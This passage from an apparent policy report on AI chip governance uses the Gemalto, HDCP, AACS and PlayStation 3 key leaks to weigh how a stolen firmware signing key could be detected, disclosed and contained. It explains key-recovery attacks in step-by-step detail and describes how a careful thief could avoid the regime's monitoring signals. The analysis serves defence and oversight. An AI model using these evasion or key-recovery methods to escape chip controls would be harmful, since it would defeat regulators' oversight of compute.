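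A SIM key is more like a chip secret than a root key, because it exposes only one phone. But the case shows how little evidence a thief may leave. An agency can record the radio signals between a phone and the network, then use the stolen key to decrypt them on its own computers. Neither the caller nor the phone company would see anything unusual. The agency could also decrypt calls it had recorded before it got the key. A state that ran smuggled AI chips on its own firmware, inside its own data centres, would be similarly hard to detect.

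Gemalto learned of the operation about five years later, when reporters contacted it, and its security team initially found no trace of it. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in the summer of 2010 but could not tell at the time who was responsible. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not keep SIM keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

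Gemalto also found problems with the documents. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies the documents listed, including the Somali company from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. At the time, it had no card-programming centres in three of the countries where the documents placed them. By its reading, only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one table had come from SIM suppliers.

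These points are good reasons to doubt that Gemalto was the source of most of the keys, but they do not show that its secure networks were untouched. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said that no one could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment so quickly. He told Motherboard that Gemalto had "no clue" whether the traces it found came from the NSA, because the agency was very good at removing evidence. The published accounts do not show how many keys, if any, the agencies took from Gemalto itself.

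### Signs that could reveal a theft

A chip regime could look for several signs of a stolen key, though a careful thief could avoid most of them.

One sign of a silent theft is signed firmware that the vendor has no record of signing. The vendor could publish a hash of every firmware file it signs in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. If an inspector then found a file with a valid signature but no entry in the log, either the vendor had failed to record it or someone else had used the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google similarly records each login token it issues, so it can recognise one that it did not issue. Unlogged firmware would be strong evidence of theft once the vendor had ruled out its own mistakes, such as a test version that an engineer forgot to record. But someone has to find the file first, and a careful thief would keep it on machines that no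 outsider examines and stop those machines from sending attestation reports.

Another sign is two machines using the same chip identity. If an identity appears in Frankfurt and a minute later in Singapore, at least one of the machines is using it falsely. The cause could be a factory error or a thief who has copied a chip's secret. A thief with the root key would produce duplicates only if their firmware could extract or misuse that secret. A careful thief would avoid this sign by copying the identity of a switched-off chip or by claiming no identity at all.

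Regulators could also compare what chips report with physical records. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each of which draws 700 watts at full load and 100 watts when idle. If the chips report that they are idle, they should need about 1 megawatt. If the site's meter shows 7 megawatts, the reports may be false, though cooling equipment and other computers could explain some of the difference. Shipment records allow a similar check, since 8,400 chips should not report from a country that has received only 8,000. A thief can forge a report more easily than an electricity bill, but could still avoid the power check by using a site where no one reads the meter.

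The vendor's own computers might hold evidence too. If the thief signed firmware on the vendor's signing machine, the machine's signature count would be higher than the number of releases on the vendor's list. If the thief copied the key and took it away, only the copying would appear in the logs, and only if the vendor had kept them. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to the systems that hold such keys, check the logs continuously, and keep them for at least two years after the key expires. A fused key never really expires, so a chip vendor would have to keep its logs until the last affected chips were out of use.

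The thief has least control over intelligence reporting. An employee might talk, a rival agency might intercept a message, or someone might leak documents, as Snowden did. If the thief is a state that keeps both the firmware and the chips at home, such a report may be the only sign of the theft, and it could take years to appear.

### What should a regulator do at 20%?

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so a regulator who sees one needs to know how worried to be. Nobody has data on how often thieves steal root keys, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a theft in any year is 1%, and an anomaly, such as a mismatch between reported use and electricity use, appears in 50% of years with a theft and 2% of years without one.

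In 10,000 such years there would be 100 years with a theft, and 50 of them would have an anomaly. The other 9,900 years would produce 198 false alarms. An anomaly would therefore be a sign of theft in 50 cases out of 248:

P(theft | anomaly) = (0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

One anomaly raises the probability of theft from 1% to about 20%, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be about 5% if false alarms appeared in 10% of ordinary years, or about 2.5% if a careful thief caused an anomaly only 5% of the time. A year without an anomaly would only reduce the probability from 1% to about 0.5%.

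The example also considers only thefts in the current year, but an earlier theft still matters because the key is fused into the chips. At 1% a year, the chance that someone has stolen the key within ten years is almost 10%. Years without an anomaly lower this figure only if the thief was using the key in a way that might have caused one. If the regulator started from 10%, the same anomaly would raise the probability of theft to about 74%.

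If an alarm has a 20% chance of reflecting a real theft, four out of five such alarms are false, so replacing every chip or announcing a theft would usually be a costly mistake. But few regulators would accept a one-in-five chance that their main source of evidence was corrupt. A simple rule is to take any step that costs less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent if the theft were real, so a $10 million investigation would be worthwhile if it could prevent more than $50 million of harm.

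Several steps would easily pass this test. The regulator could ask the vendor to match every signature it has made against its release records, and save a copy of the approved firmware list in case the thief can alter it. Inspectors could visit the site with the anomaly and read the firmware on a sample of chips. Until the inspectors had finished, the regulator could postpone any decision that relied on chip reports alone, such as whether to grant a large new export licence. These steps are all easy to reverse if the alarm turns out to be false.

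A second anomaly with the same error rates would raise the probability from 20% to about 86% if it was independent of the first. Two bad readings from the same broken meter would count as only one. Suppose instead that inspectors would find the thief's firmware in 60% of real thefts and would never mistake genuine firmware for it. If they found nothing, the probability would fall from 20% to about 9%, which is still nine times the starting figure. The regulator might remain in doubt for years, as Microsoft's customers did.

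### Who would admit to a suspected theft?

A public leak can't be hidden, but when a silent theft is suspected, the people with the best evidence may have the most to lose by sharing it. After the SIM card story, Gemalto's market value fell by half a billion dollars at one point, according to The Intercept, and phone companies on several continents demanded answers. A chip vendor could expect similar pressure, along with demands for replacement chips.

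The regulator would have its own reasons to stay quiet. Announcing the theft would alert smugglers that a working key existed, and might persuade legislators that the whole scheme had failed. Chip owners who sell attested computing services would also want silence, to protect their business, and an intelligence agency that had learned of the theft from a spy would want to protect the spy.

Some of these reasons are not selfish. Early evidence is often wrong, and companies want to be sure before they say anything. Microsoft delayed contacting the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, until it could confirm more details of the intrusion. But it later published an explanation too soon. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) said that the company's major investigations were complete and that the group had most probably found the key in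 a crash dump, a copy of its memory that a computer saves when it fails.

Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The update told customers that no further action was needed. Microsoft had earlier told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers had been assessing their own risk believing that Microsoft knew how the theft had happened.

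An advance agreement on disclosure would take some of this decision away from people under pressure. It should specify what evidence triggers a report, who must receive the report, and how quickly. For example, a vendor might have three days to tell the regulator about any valid signature it could not match to its own records, and the regulator might then have 30 days to tell owners unless it had found an innocent explanation. The trigger should be something an auditor can check, because a company required to report only when it "believed" a theft had occurred could always ask for more time to decide.

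The panel's recommendations to cloud providers would also suit chip vendors. The panel says providers should report suspected state attacks to the US government even when no law requires it, be open about what they do not know, and promptly correct public statements that turn out to be wrong. It also suggests that the government write the duty to report into its contracts. A chip regime could make the same duty a condition of selling governed chips.

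One objection to such a rule is that a thief who heard that investigators were close might use the key before it lost its value. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the threshold for using a method falls when its persistence falls, so a state that had been saving the key for a war might decide to use it at once. This is a good reason to keep the first report confidential, but a weak reason to leave owners uninformed indefinitely, because they could be the target.

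A vendor might also avoid looking for evidence that it would have to report. The rule would therefore need to require logs and outside audits, and should not punish a vendor for promptly reporting what turns out to be a false alarm.

Choosing who receives the report is harder, because the government that receives it might be the thief. American and British agencies allegedly targeted Gemalto, and the United States was also the company's largest single market and bought its passport covers. A rule requiring Gemalto to report only to the US government would have sent the evidence to one of the suspects. An international chip regime would need at least two recipients with opposing interests, so that neither could suppress the report alone.

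## How did copy-protection schemes survive the leak of their keys?

Home video offers two well-documented cases in which secret keys became public and manufacturers could not recall the devices that relied on them. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and on the discontinued HD DVD format. Hackers published AACS keys in 2007 and the HDCP master key in 2010, yet companies kept using both schemes. None of these keys signed firmware, so the cases are better evidence of how companies and customers respond to a public leak than of what a thief could do to a chip.

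### How one matrix produced every HDCP key

Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC licenses it to manufacturers. Before a player sends video, it has to check that the screen is a licensed model and establish a shared secret key with it for encrypting the signal. This has to work between any player and any screen, without contacting a server.

In the original design, HDCP 1.x, the licensor did this with a single secret, a matrix of 40 rows and 40 columns of large numbers. It gave each device a public identifier, which is a choice of 20 of the 40 rows, and added those rows together to produce the device's 40 private numbers. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the idea with only four numbers per device in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006). His figures fit this matrix:

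| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Device A's identifier selects rows 1 and 2, so its private numbers are the sums of those rows, (26, 19, 12, 7). Device B's identifier selects rows 2 and 4, which gives (13, 13, 22, 5). When someone connects the devices, they exchange identifiers. A adds its second and fourth numbers, 19 + 7, and gets 26. B adds its first and second numbers, 13 + 13, and also gets 26. The answers match because the matrix is symmetric, so both devices have added up the same entries. An eavesdropper who sees only the identifiers cannot do either sum. (In the real system, players use the matrix's rows and screens use its columns, but the principle is the same.)

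The scheme is weak because each device's private numbers are plain sums of rows from the licensor's secret matrix. Suppose an attacker also opens device C, which uses rows 1 and 3 and holds (22, 16, 5, 19), and device D, which uses rows 2 and 3 and holds (10, 21, 11, 14). Adding A's numbers to C's and subtracting D's cancels rows 2 and 3 and leaves twice row 1, or (38, 14, 6, 12), which the attacker halves to get row 1. Subtracting row 1 from A's numbers gives row 2, subtracting it from C's gives row 3, and subtracting row 2 from B's gives row 4. The attacker now has the whole matrix and can produce keys for any device, as the licensor can.

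*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the same attack would work on the real matrix. The matrix has 40 rows, so an attacker needs keys from at least 40 devices, with identifiers varied enough for the equations to determine every row. In the paper's simulations, 40 random identifiers were enough 29.5% of the time, 44 were enough 94% of the time, and 50 were almost always enough. Devices reveal their identifiers freely, so an attacker could check that a set would work before opening any of the devices. An ordinary computer could then do the algebra in seconds. The real arithmetic wraps around at 2^56, which leaves some ambiguity when dividing by two, but the paper proved that the recovered matrix would still produce working keys.

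An attacker could take apart 40 devices or extract keys from 40 video programs. Becoming a licensee would be simpler, because the licence let manufacturers buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000. Crosby and colleagues wrote that the licensor was in effect selling a large part of its master secret to every customer.

The designers had chosen this scheme to save money. They told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a circuit, which ruled out the standard public-key methods of the time. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure version would need just under 30,000.

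Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, gave a similar warning that year. He told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He would not publish his method because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking copy protection. The warnings had little effect. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), Felten wrote that, as far as he could tell, Hollywood was relying on HDCP as it had planned to five years earlier.

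### What happened when the matrix became public

HDCP's designers had planned for the keys of individual devices to leak. The original specification, Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), describes "renewability", which lets a player identify a compromised device and stop sending it protected video. If a pirate copied the keys from one television, the licensor could add that television's identifier to a blocklist, and new discs would carry the list to players.

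Blocking identifiers works only while the licensor alone can create keys. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 rows from 40, and anyone with the matrix can calculate working private numbers for each of them. If the licensor blocked one identifier, a pirate could switch to another. The pirate could also copy the identifier of a real television, so that blocking it would cut off an honest customer too.

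By 14 September 2010, someone had posted the matrix, about 11 kilobytes of data, on the text-sharing site Pastebin. Two days later, Intel confirmed that it was genuine but was still investigating how anyone had obtained it, Silicon UK reported. In their 2024 talk *The master key*, segher and Wanda said that they had derived the matrix from public sources and cheap hardware and posted it. Their account is plausible, because researchers at Stony Brook University, including one of Crosby's co-authors, announced in January 2011 that they had recovered the same matrix from 41 monitors. If it is true, the licensor had itself given away the secret, a little in each device, and no one broke into Intel or bribed an employee.

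Intel did not recall any devices. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Fox News that Intel's tests had produced device keys that worked with genuine ones (*HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms*). He argued that a pirate would still have to manufacture a chip, at considerable expense, to use such keys, and that Intel could enforce its licences in court. He told Dark Reading that he expected HDCP to carry on as before (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). According to TechPowerUp, he also pointed to the large number of licensed devices already in use.

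The hardware barrier to piracy was lower than Waldrop suggested. In November 2011 Benno Lomb and Tim Güneysu, of Ruhr University Bochum, broke HDCP's encryption with a commercially available chip that users can reprogram, so nobody had to manufacture a new one. Other observers had also thought that hardware would slow pirates down. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quoted a report that the likely threat was black-market equipment from unscrupulous manufacturers, not a program that anyone could download.

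HDCP was probably never the main obstacle to copying. Video travels over the cable uncompressed, so a two-hour film in full high definition at 24 frames a second takes up more than a terabyte, compared with at most 50 gigabytes on a Blu-ray disc. Hackers had been decrypting the discs since 2007, and a pirate who could do that had little reason to record from the cable. The leak gave pirates something they mostly did not need, so HDCP's survival is weak evidence that a scheme can lose its master key safely. A stolen chip key would do more damage if the other ways around the rules, such as renting chips abroad, were harder.

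### A new design, and the long life of the old one

Digital Content Protection had published the first version of HDCP 2 in October 2008, almost two years before the leak. HDCP 2 shares little with the original design except its name, its licensor and its way of listing blocked devices. Each screen has its own pair of keys and a certificate signed by the licensor. According to Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide*, the player uses the licensor's public key to check the screen's certificate and the signature on the blocklist. It then encrypts a fresh secret with the screen's public key, so that only that screen can decrypt it. Synopsys' *Understanding HDMI & HDCP 2.2 Authentication* describes a further "locality check", in which the screen must answer within a few milliseconds to show that it is nearby, much as a governed chip would have to answer a landmark server.

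Under HDCP 2, an attacker who opened 40 screens, or even 40,000, would learn only the secrets of those screens, which are not computed from the licensor's signing key. But that key is now a single point of failure like the one in AI chips, because every player has its public half built in. Anyone who stole the secret half could certify unlicensed screens that any HDCP 2 player would accept.

The new version also had flaws. In Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green examined version 2.1. In that version, a screen encrypted a shared secret and gave it to the player to store. Encrypting the result again undid the encryption, so an attacker posing as a player could send the encrypted secret to the screen and get it back unencrypted. Version 2.2 fixed this in October 2012 by having the screen add a random number, but a player was safe only if it also refused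 the older versions.

Old devices remained a problem for the same reason. Film companies can now mark video, typically in ultra-high definition, so that players will not send it to a screen with HDCP 1. In 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky began selling a box that accepted video protected by HDCP 2.2. Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection sued, and the parties settled in May 2016. LegendSky had argued that its box converted the protection to an older version rather than removing it. But the master key for HDCP 1 was public, so the conversion would make the new protection largely useless. A chip regime would face a similar risk if its rules let new, governed chips pass work to an older, affected generation.

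HDCP 1 stayed in use for years after the leak. Two years after it, Green told his readers that HDCP 1 was probably running in their televisions. Güneysu predicted that the weakness would remain a problem for years because newer equipment still had to work with older devices, CDRinfo reported. Digital Content Protection LLC raised the price of HDCP 1 keys in March 2024 and still offers manufacturers a licence to build HDCP 1 products. Versions 1.0 to 1.4 also appear in W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025), which lists the HDCP versions that websites can check for when they play protected video.

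These records show that companies were still supporting and selling HDCP 1 more than 13 years after the leak, but not how many devices relied on it. Stephen Balogh, the licensor's president, has said that more than 500 companies have licensed HDCP and that the licensor has issued over 11 billion keys. His figures are undated and do not separate the two designs.

### AACS and its tree of keys

The scheme used on DVDs had no way to revoke a player's keys, and it collapsed in 1999. AACS's designers expected some players to leak their keys, so they let the licensor make new discs that a compromised player could not read.

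The film on a disc is encrypted with a title key. To get that key, a player needs a second secret, the media key, which it combines with an identifier from the disc. The disc stores the media key in encrypted form in a file called the media key block. The contents of this file determine which players can recover the media key, and the licensor can change them for new discs.

In a simplified version with eight players, the players sit along the bottom of a tree, with four pairs above them, two groups of four above the pairs, and one group of eight at the top. Each player, pair and group has its own key, and a player holds the four keys on its path to the top. Player 3, for example, holds its own key and the keys for players 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If all the players are trustworthy, the licensor encrypts the media key once, with the key for 1–8, and every player can decrypt it.

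If hackers extract player 3's four keys, the licensor stops using those keys on new discs. Instead, it encrypts the media key three times, once each with the key for players 1–2, the key for player 4 alone, and the key for players 5–8. The other seven players can still play new discs without new keys, but player 3 and anyone who has copied its keys cannot.

In this simple scheme, excluding one of about a billion players would take 30 entries. AACS uses a more compact version, called a subset-difference tree, in which a single entry can cover everyone in a group except a smaller group within it. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players there are, so excluding one player takes one entry. In exchange, each player has to store more keys.

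The AACS hackers extracted keys from particular players, so the licensor could retire those keys and keep the rest of the key tree. HDCP could not recover this way after its master key matrix leaked. Its blocklist could exclude individual identifiers, but anyone with the matrix could keep generating new ones.

### The race of 2007

The weak point was software that played discs on ordinary computers. To play a film, the program had to keep the keys in the computer's memory, where the owner could look for them with a debugger, a tool for inspecting running software. By January 2007, decrypted HD DVD films were appearing on file-sharing networks.

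Hackers then found a "processing key", which was more useful than the key to a single film. A player calculates this key from its own stored keys and uses it to unlock the media key. On the first discs, all players calculated the same processing key, much as all eight players in the example could use the key at the top of the tree. The key the hackers found could therefore help decrypt every AACS disc released up to that point.

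| Date in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 February | News spread that hackers had published the processing key for the first media key block |
| 24 February | A hacker announced the discovery of a device key from WinDVD, a software player |
| 16 April | The licensing body said it had revoked the keys of WinDVD and PowerDVD, another software player, and users could install patches with new keys |
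| April | The licensing body's lawyers sent takedown notices to websites that carried the processing key |
| Around 1 May | Users of Digg, a news-sharing site, reposted the key en masse after the site tried to remove it, and Digg gave up |
| 17 May | Hackers had defeated the next version of the media key block in use |
| 22 May | The first films with that version, the *Matrix* trilogy, went on sale |
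| 23 May | Someone posted the new processing key in a comment on Felten's blog |

The takedown notices failed because the key was a short number that anyone could retype, and trying to suppress it gave people a reason to. Removing it from the internet would have achieved little, since hackers who wanted it already had it.

The renewal technically worked as designed. The old processing key did not open the new discs, and people who used the two revoked programs had to install the patches to watch new films. But the patched programs still had to hold keys in the memory of a computer that someone else controlled, and hackers defeated the new version five days before the discs went on sale.

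Later rounds varied in length. Hackers defeated version 7 of the media key block within five days of its release in April 2008, and version 8 on the day of its release that August. Versions 9 and 12, released in September and October 2008, each lasted about six months. These dates are only a rough measure of security because some refer to published keys and others to commercial copying programs. SlySoft, which sold one of these programs, kept its methods secret and claimed that revocation would not affect it. Secrecy could help such a company because the licensor must work out which player's keys a program is using before it can exclude that player.

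The licensor kept issuing new versions, including one in about August 2022, but none could protect the discs that people already owned. A disc pressed in 2006 still has its original media key block, and the key published in 2007 will still unlock it.

### What survived

Both schemes survived commercially. Manufacturers kept buying licences, shops kept selling players and discs, and the law still discouraged companies from selling copying devices openly. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned" but predicted that mainstream companies would probably keep using it. He thought its main role had been to shape the electronics market. The licensor's later behaviour is consistent with this view, since Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) still has terms for revoking individual devices,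 although the published matrix lets anyone create replacement keys for HDCP 1.

Even weak encryption could give the industry legal protection. A commenter on Felten's 2006 post argued that the industry mainly needed some encryption on the cable, because US law would then let it stop companies from selling unauthorised recorders. On this view, the scheme would keep much of its value to the licensor even after the master key leaked.

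Copy protection also continued to inconvenience customers after the leak. Felten complained that HDCP gave electronics one more way to fail to work with a television, and he did not expect the leak to change that. People with pirated copies of a film avoided the problem. A chip regime could create the same problem if honest owners had to keep renewing licences and reporting to verifiers while smugglers ran firmware that did neither.

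### How far the comparison holds for chips

In one respect, film companies had a harder problem than a chip regulator would have, because someone who decrypts a single disc can supply copies of the film to everyone on the internet. Computing power can't be copied, so if someone frees one chip out of a million identical ones, the regime loses control of only a millionth of the computing power. An evader who wants 10,000 ungoverned chips has to buy or smuggle 10,000 chips, then house, cool and power them.

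However, firmware without a licence check and trained AI models can both spread as films do. If the regime is meant to stop anyone from creating a particularly dangerous model, one successful training run on ungoverned chips might defeat it, because others could copy the model and run it on far fewer chips than training required.

Film companies can also tolerate far more leakage than a chip regulator can. A studio that loses 5% of its sales to piracy still has the other 95%, and it matters little whether the pirates are thousands of individuals or one large group. For a chip regulator, who holds the escaped chips could matter a great deal. Suppose a regime covers 2 million chips, 5% of them escape its control, and the training run it is meant to prevent needs 50,000. If those 100,000 chips are split evenly among 1,000 owners who cannot combine them, no owner can carry out the run, but a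 single state with all of them can carry out two at once.

How much leakage a regime can accept therefore depends on its purpose. Export controls that aim to make computing more expensive for a rival could still be useful if a few per cent of chips escaped. A treaty that capped the size of training runs might not survive a single large violation, even if every other country complied.

The AACS licensor also had leverage that a chip regulator would lack. Customers wanted new films, which only players with valid keys could decrypt, so an owner who refused the patch could play only old discs. Deleting a check from the player would not get around this, because the film would still be encrypted. A chip needs no regular supply of anything like new films, because forged firmware can leave out the licence check.

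A chip vendor could try to gain similar leverage by encrypting its newest software so that only governed chips could use it. Smugglers would then fall behind as the software improved, but their chips would keep running the old versions. The vendor would also face the film industry's problem, because anyone who extracted one decrypted copy could share it with every smuggler.

Legal threats would work less well against the people that chip controls are mainly meant to stop. Intel could rely on the courts because a company that wants to sell televisions in American shops has to obey American law. Dark Reading noted that illegal devices were more likely to appear in countries such as China, where enforcement was weaker. If a chip key leaked, large cloud companies in cooperating countries would probably keep following the rules for the same reasons television makers did, but a foreign government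 running smuggled chips in its own data centres would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

A governed chip's root key should at least be harder to extract than HDCP's master key. Every HDCP device held sums of values from the master secret, so anyone with enough devices could recover it. Governed chips don't contain the secret half of their root key, so an attacker couldn't extract it from them no matter how many they opened.

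That protection depends on the vendor making its signatures correctly. In 2010, segher, one of the speakers in the 2024 talk, also worked out private keys for Sony's PlayStation 3 games console. Sony's signature scheme needed a fresh random number for each signature, but Sony had reused the same number. Anyone with two such signatures could calculate the private key by simple algebra, without access to Sony's signing machine. The console is a closer parallel to an AI chip than a television is, because Sony used signatures to control which software the console would run. If a chip vendor made the same mistake, anyone could calculate its root key from two of its published firmware updates.

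HDCP's licensor could leave old televisions alone because customers would eventually replace them, and film companies could restrict their most valuable video to newer screens in the meantime. A regulator that tolerated an old generation of chips would also have to wait for owners to replace them, but the owners could use those chips to train AI models until then.

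## How long would an ungoverned chip generation matter?

If the vendor stopped selling the affected generation and the industry kept growing at its recent pace, the old chips' share of the world's AI computing power might fall from 40% to about 6% in two years. Most of the chips would still work, though, and better algorithms would let their owners train more capable models on them each year. A regulator might be able to wait for that share to shrink if it only wants to keep a rival behind, but it could not if it wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability.

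### Four kinds of chip life

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts run from two years to well over six, partly because people mean different things by "lasts".

| Kind of life | What ends it | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chip fails and nobody repairs it | Often more than six years, on evidence from older chips |
| Accounting | The owner has written off the purchase price | Usually four to six years |
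| Commercial | The chip costs more to run than it earns, or takes up power that a newer chip could use better | Disputed, from two or three years to more than six |
| Frontier | Developers stop using the design for the largest training runs | 2.3 to 4.5 years after release |

Good evidence on how long chips physically last comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that got most of its computing power from 18,688 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia now sells for AI. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports how long those GPUs survived, using data that covers more than 100,000 years of their combined running time.

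A later statistical paper, *SSH-Net* (2026), used a cleaned version of the same records covering 19,319 GPUs, more than the machine held at any one time. It counted each GPU's first failure. In 1,127 cases the host computer lost its connection to the GPU, and in 3,093 cases two bits of memory flipped at once, which the hardware can detect but not correct. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as the two major errors that could lead operators to replace a GPU. About 78% of the GPUs had no recorded failure of either kind.

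Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a crude rate of about 4% a year. If that rate held steady, about two thirds of the chips would have had no such failure after ten years. The actual rate varied, and some GPUs spent less time in the machine than others. But *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that Titan ran from 2012 until its operators decommissioned it in the summer of 2019, so most of its GPUs left service when the machine was retired.

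Titan's owners also had to carry out three rounds of repairs, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards, and a smuggler might lack the help to do the same. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away, and that GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage. Titan's GPUs drew up to 235 watts each, compared with 700 for an H100, so the newer chips could wear out faster in a badly cooled building.

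Evidence on newer chips is thinner. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined 206 computers with Nvidia Ampere GPUs, the generation that includes the A100, and found that errors persisted for about 320 GPU-hours in total. That is very little, but it excludes the work users lost when their jobs crashed, and it does not show how many chips will still run in their eighth year.

Accounting life is easier to look up but less informative. A company that buys a $25,000 chip and expects to use it for five years records a cost of $5,000 in each of those years, which accountants call depreciation. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the period for their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, and Meta moved to five and a half years in 2025. Amazon instead cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing so quickly. These periods apply to servers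 in general, and a chip does not stop working once it is fully depreciated.

### The dispute over commercial life

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating AI hardware too slowly. He argued that they should not assume the hardware lasts longer than Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, answered that his A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked. He said that when the contract on a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Both men had a financial interest in the dispute, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Intrator's company rents out old chips.

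Chips may stay in use for a long time because they cost little to run once bought. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.4 kilowatts costs about 11 cents an hour, or around $1,000 a year. The owner should keep the chip running as long as its rental income covers electricity, space and upkeep, regardless of the purchase price, which has already been spent.

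Ungoverned chips are most likely to have a short life where electricity is scarce. Leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, a chip released five years later would do about 5.4 times as much work for the same power. A data centre that cannot get a bigger grid connection might therefore replace working chips with newer ones.

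Events in 2026 have favoured the longer estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a newer site. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 and has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s. The price rise covers the whole market, not just older chips, and it reflects a shortage that could end. But a chip generation that was technically obsolete after three years would have been hard to rent out on such terms.

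Retiring chips early would not necessarily help a regulator. If a cloud company in Texas replaces its H100s because it is short of power, the old chips may go to a second-hand dealer, and then to a buyer who has plenty of power but cannot legally get anything newer. That buyer's alternative to an H100 would be no chip at all, so depreciation schedules and American rental prices would matter little to them. For the owners regulators worry about most, a chip's physical life is the best guide to how long it would matter.

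### Life at the frontier of training

Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using a chip design for the largest training runs. It looked at models that were among the ten largest by training computation when published, and counted the years from a design's release to the last such model known to have used it. For five designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100 in 2017, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For seven older designs the median was 2.6 years.

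The analysis left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use that design again. The figures are slightly too high, since companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Five designs is a small sample, and the analysis dates from March 2025.

Frontier life is measured from the release of the chip's design. If a key leaked two years after the release, a chip with a typical frontier life would have about two more years left. But frontier life ends when companies that can buy better chips switch to them. The old chips could still train models as large as any they had trained before, even though those models would no longer count as the largest.

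### How quickly the generation's share would shrink

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold computing capacity equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7, one of its newest chips in the database, counts as about 2.3. The total is uncertain because companies rarely disclose exact sales, and most of the individual estimates have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two. Chips also take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

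The growth of this stock determines how fast an old generation fades. If sales of the affected generation stop and its chips keep working, its capacity stays the same while the world total is multiplied each year by a growth factor, g. After t years its share is:

share after t years = starting share / g^t

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also reported that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate, so 2.6 is a better guide to the next few years than 3.3.

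| Yearly growth factor | Share at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (average since 2022) | 40% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.6 (latest year) | 40% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 1.5 (an assumed slowdown) | 40% | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| 1.0 (no growth) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At 2.6, the old generation's share halves about every nine months.

Past generations of Nvidia chips have followed this pattern closely. In Epoch AI's data, the Ampere generation fell from 87% of Nvidia's total capacity at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later. Nvidia's total grew about 4.6-fold in that time, so the formula gives 19%. Volta, the generation before it, fell from 74% at the end of 2020 to 12% at the end of 2022, and the formula also gives 12%. Ampere's own capacity, in operations per second, rose by about a tenth as its share fell, so almost all of the decline in its share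 came from new chips.

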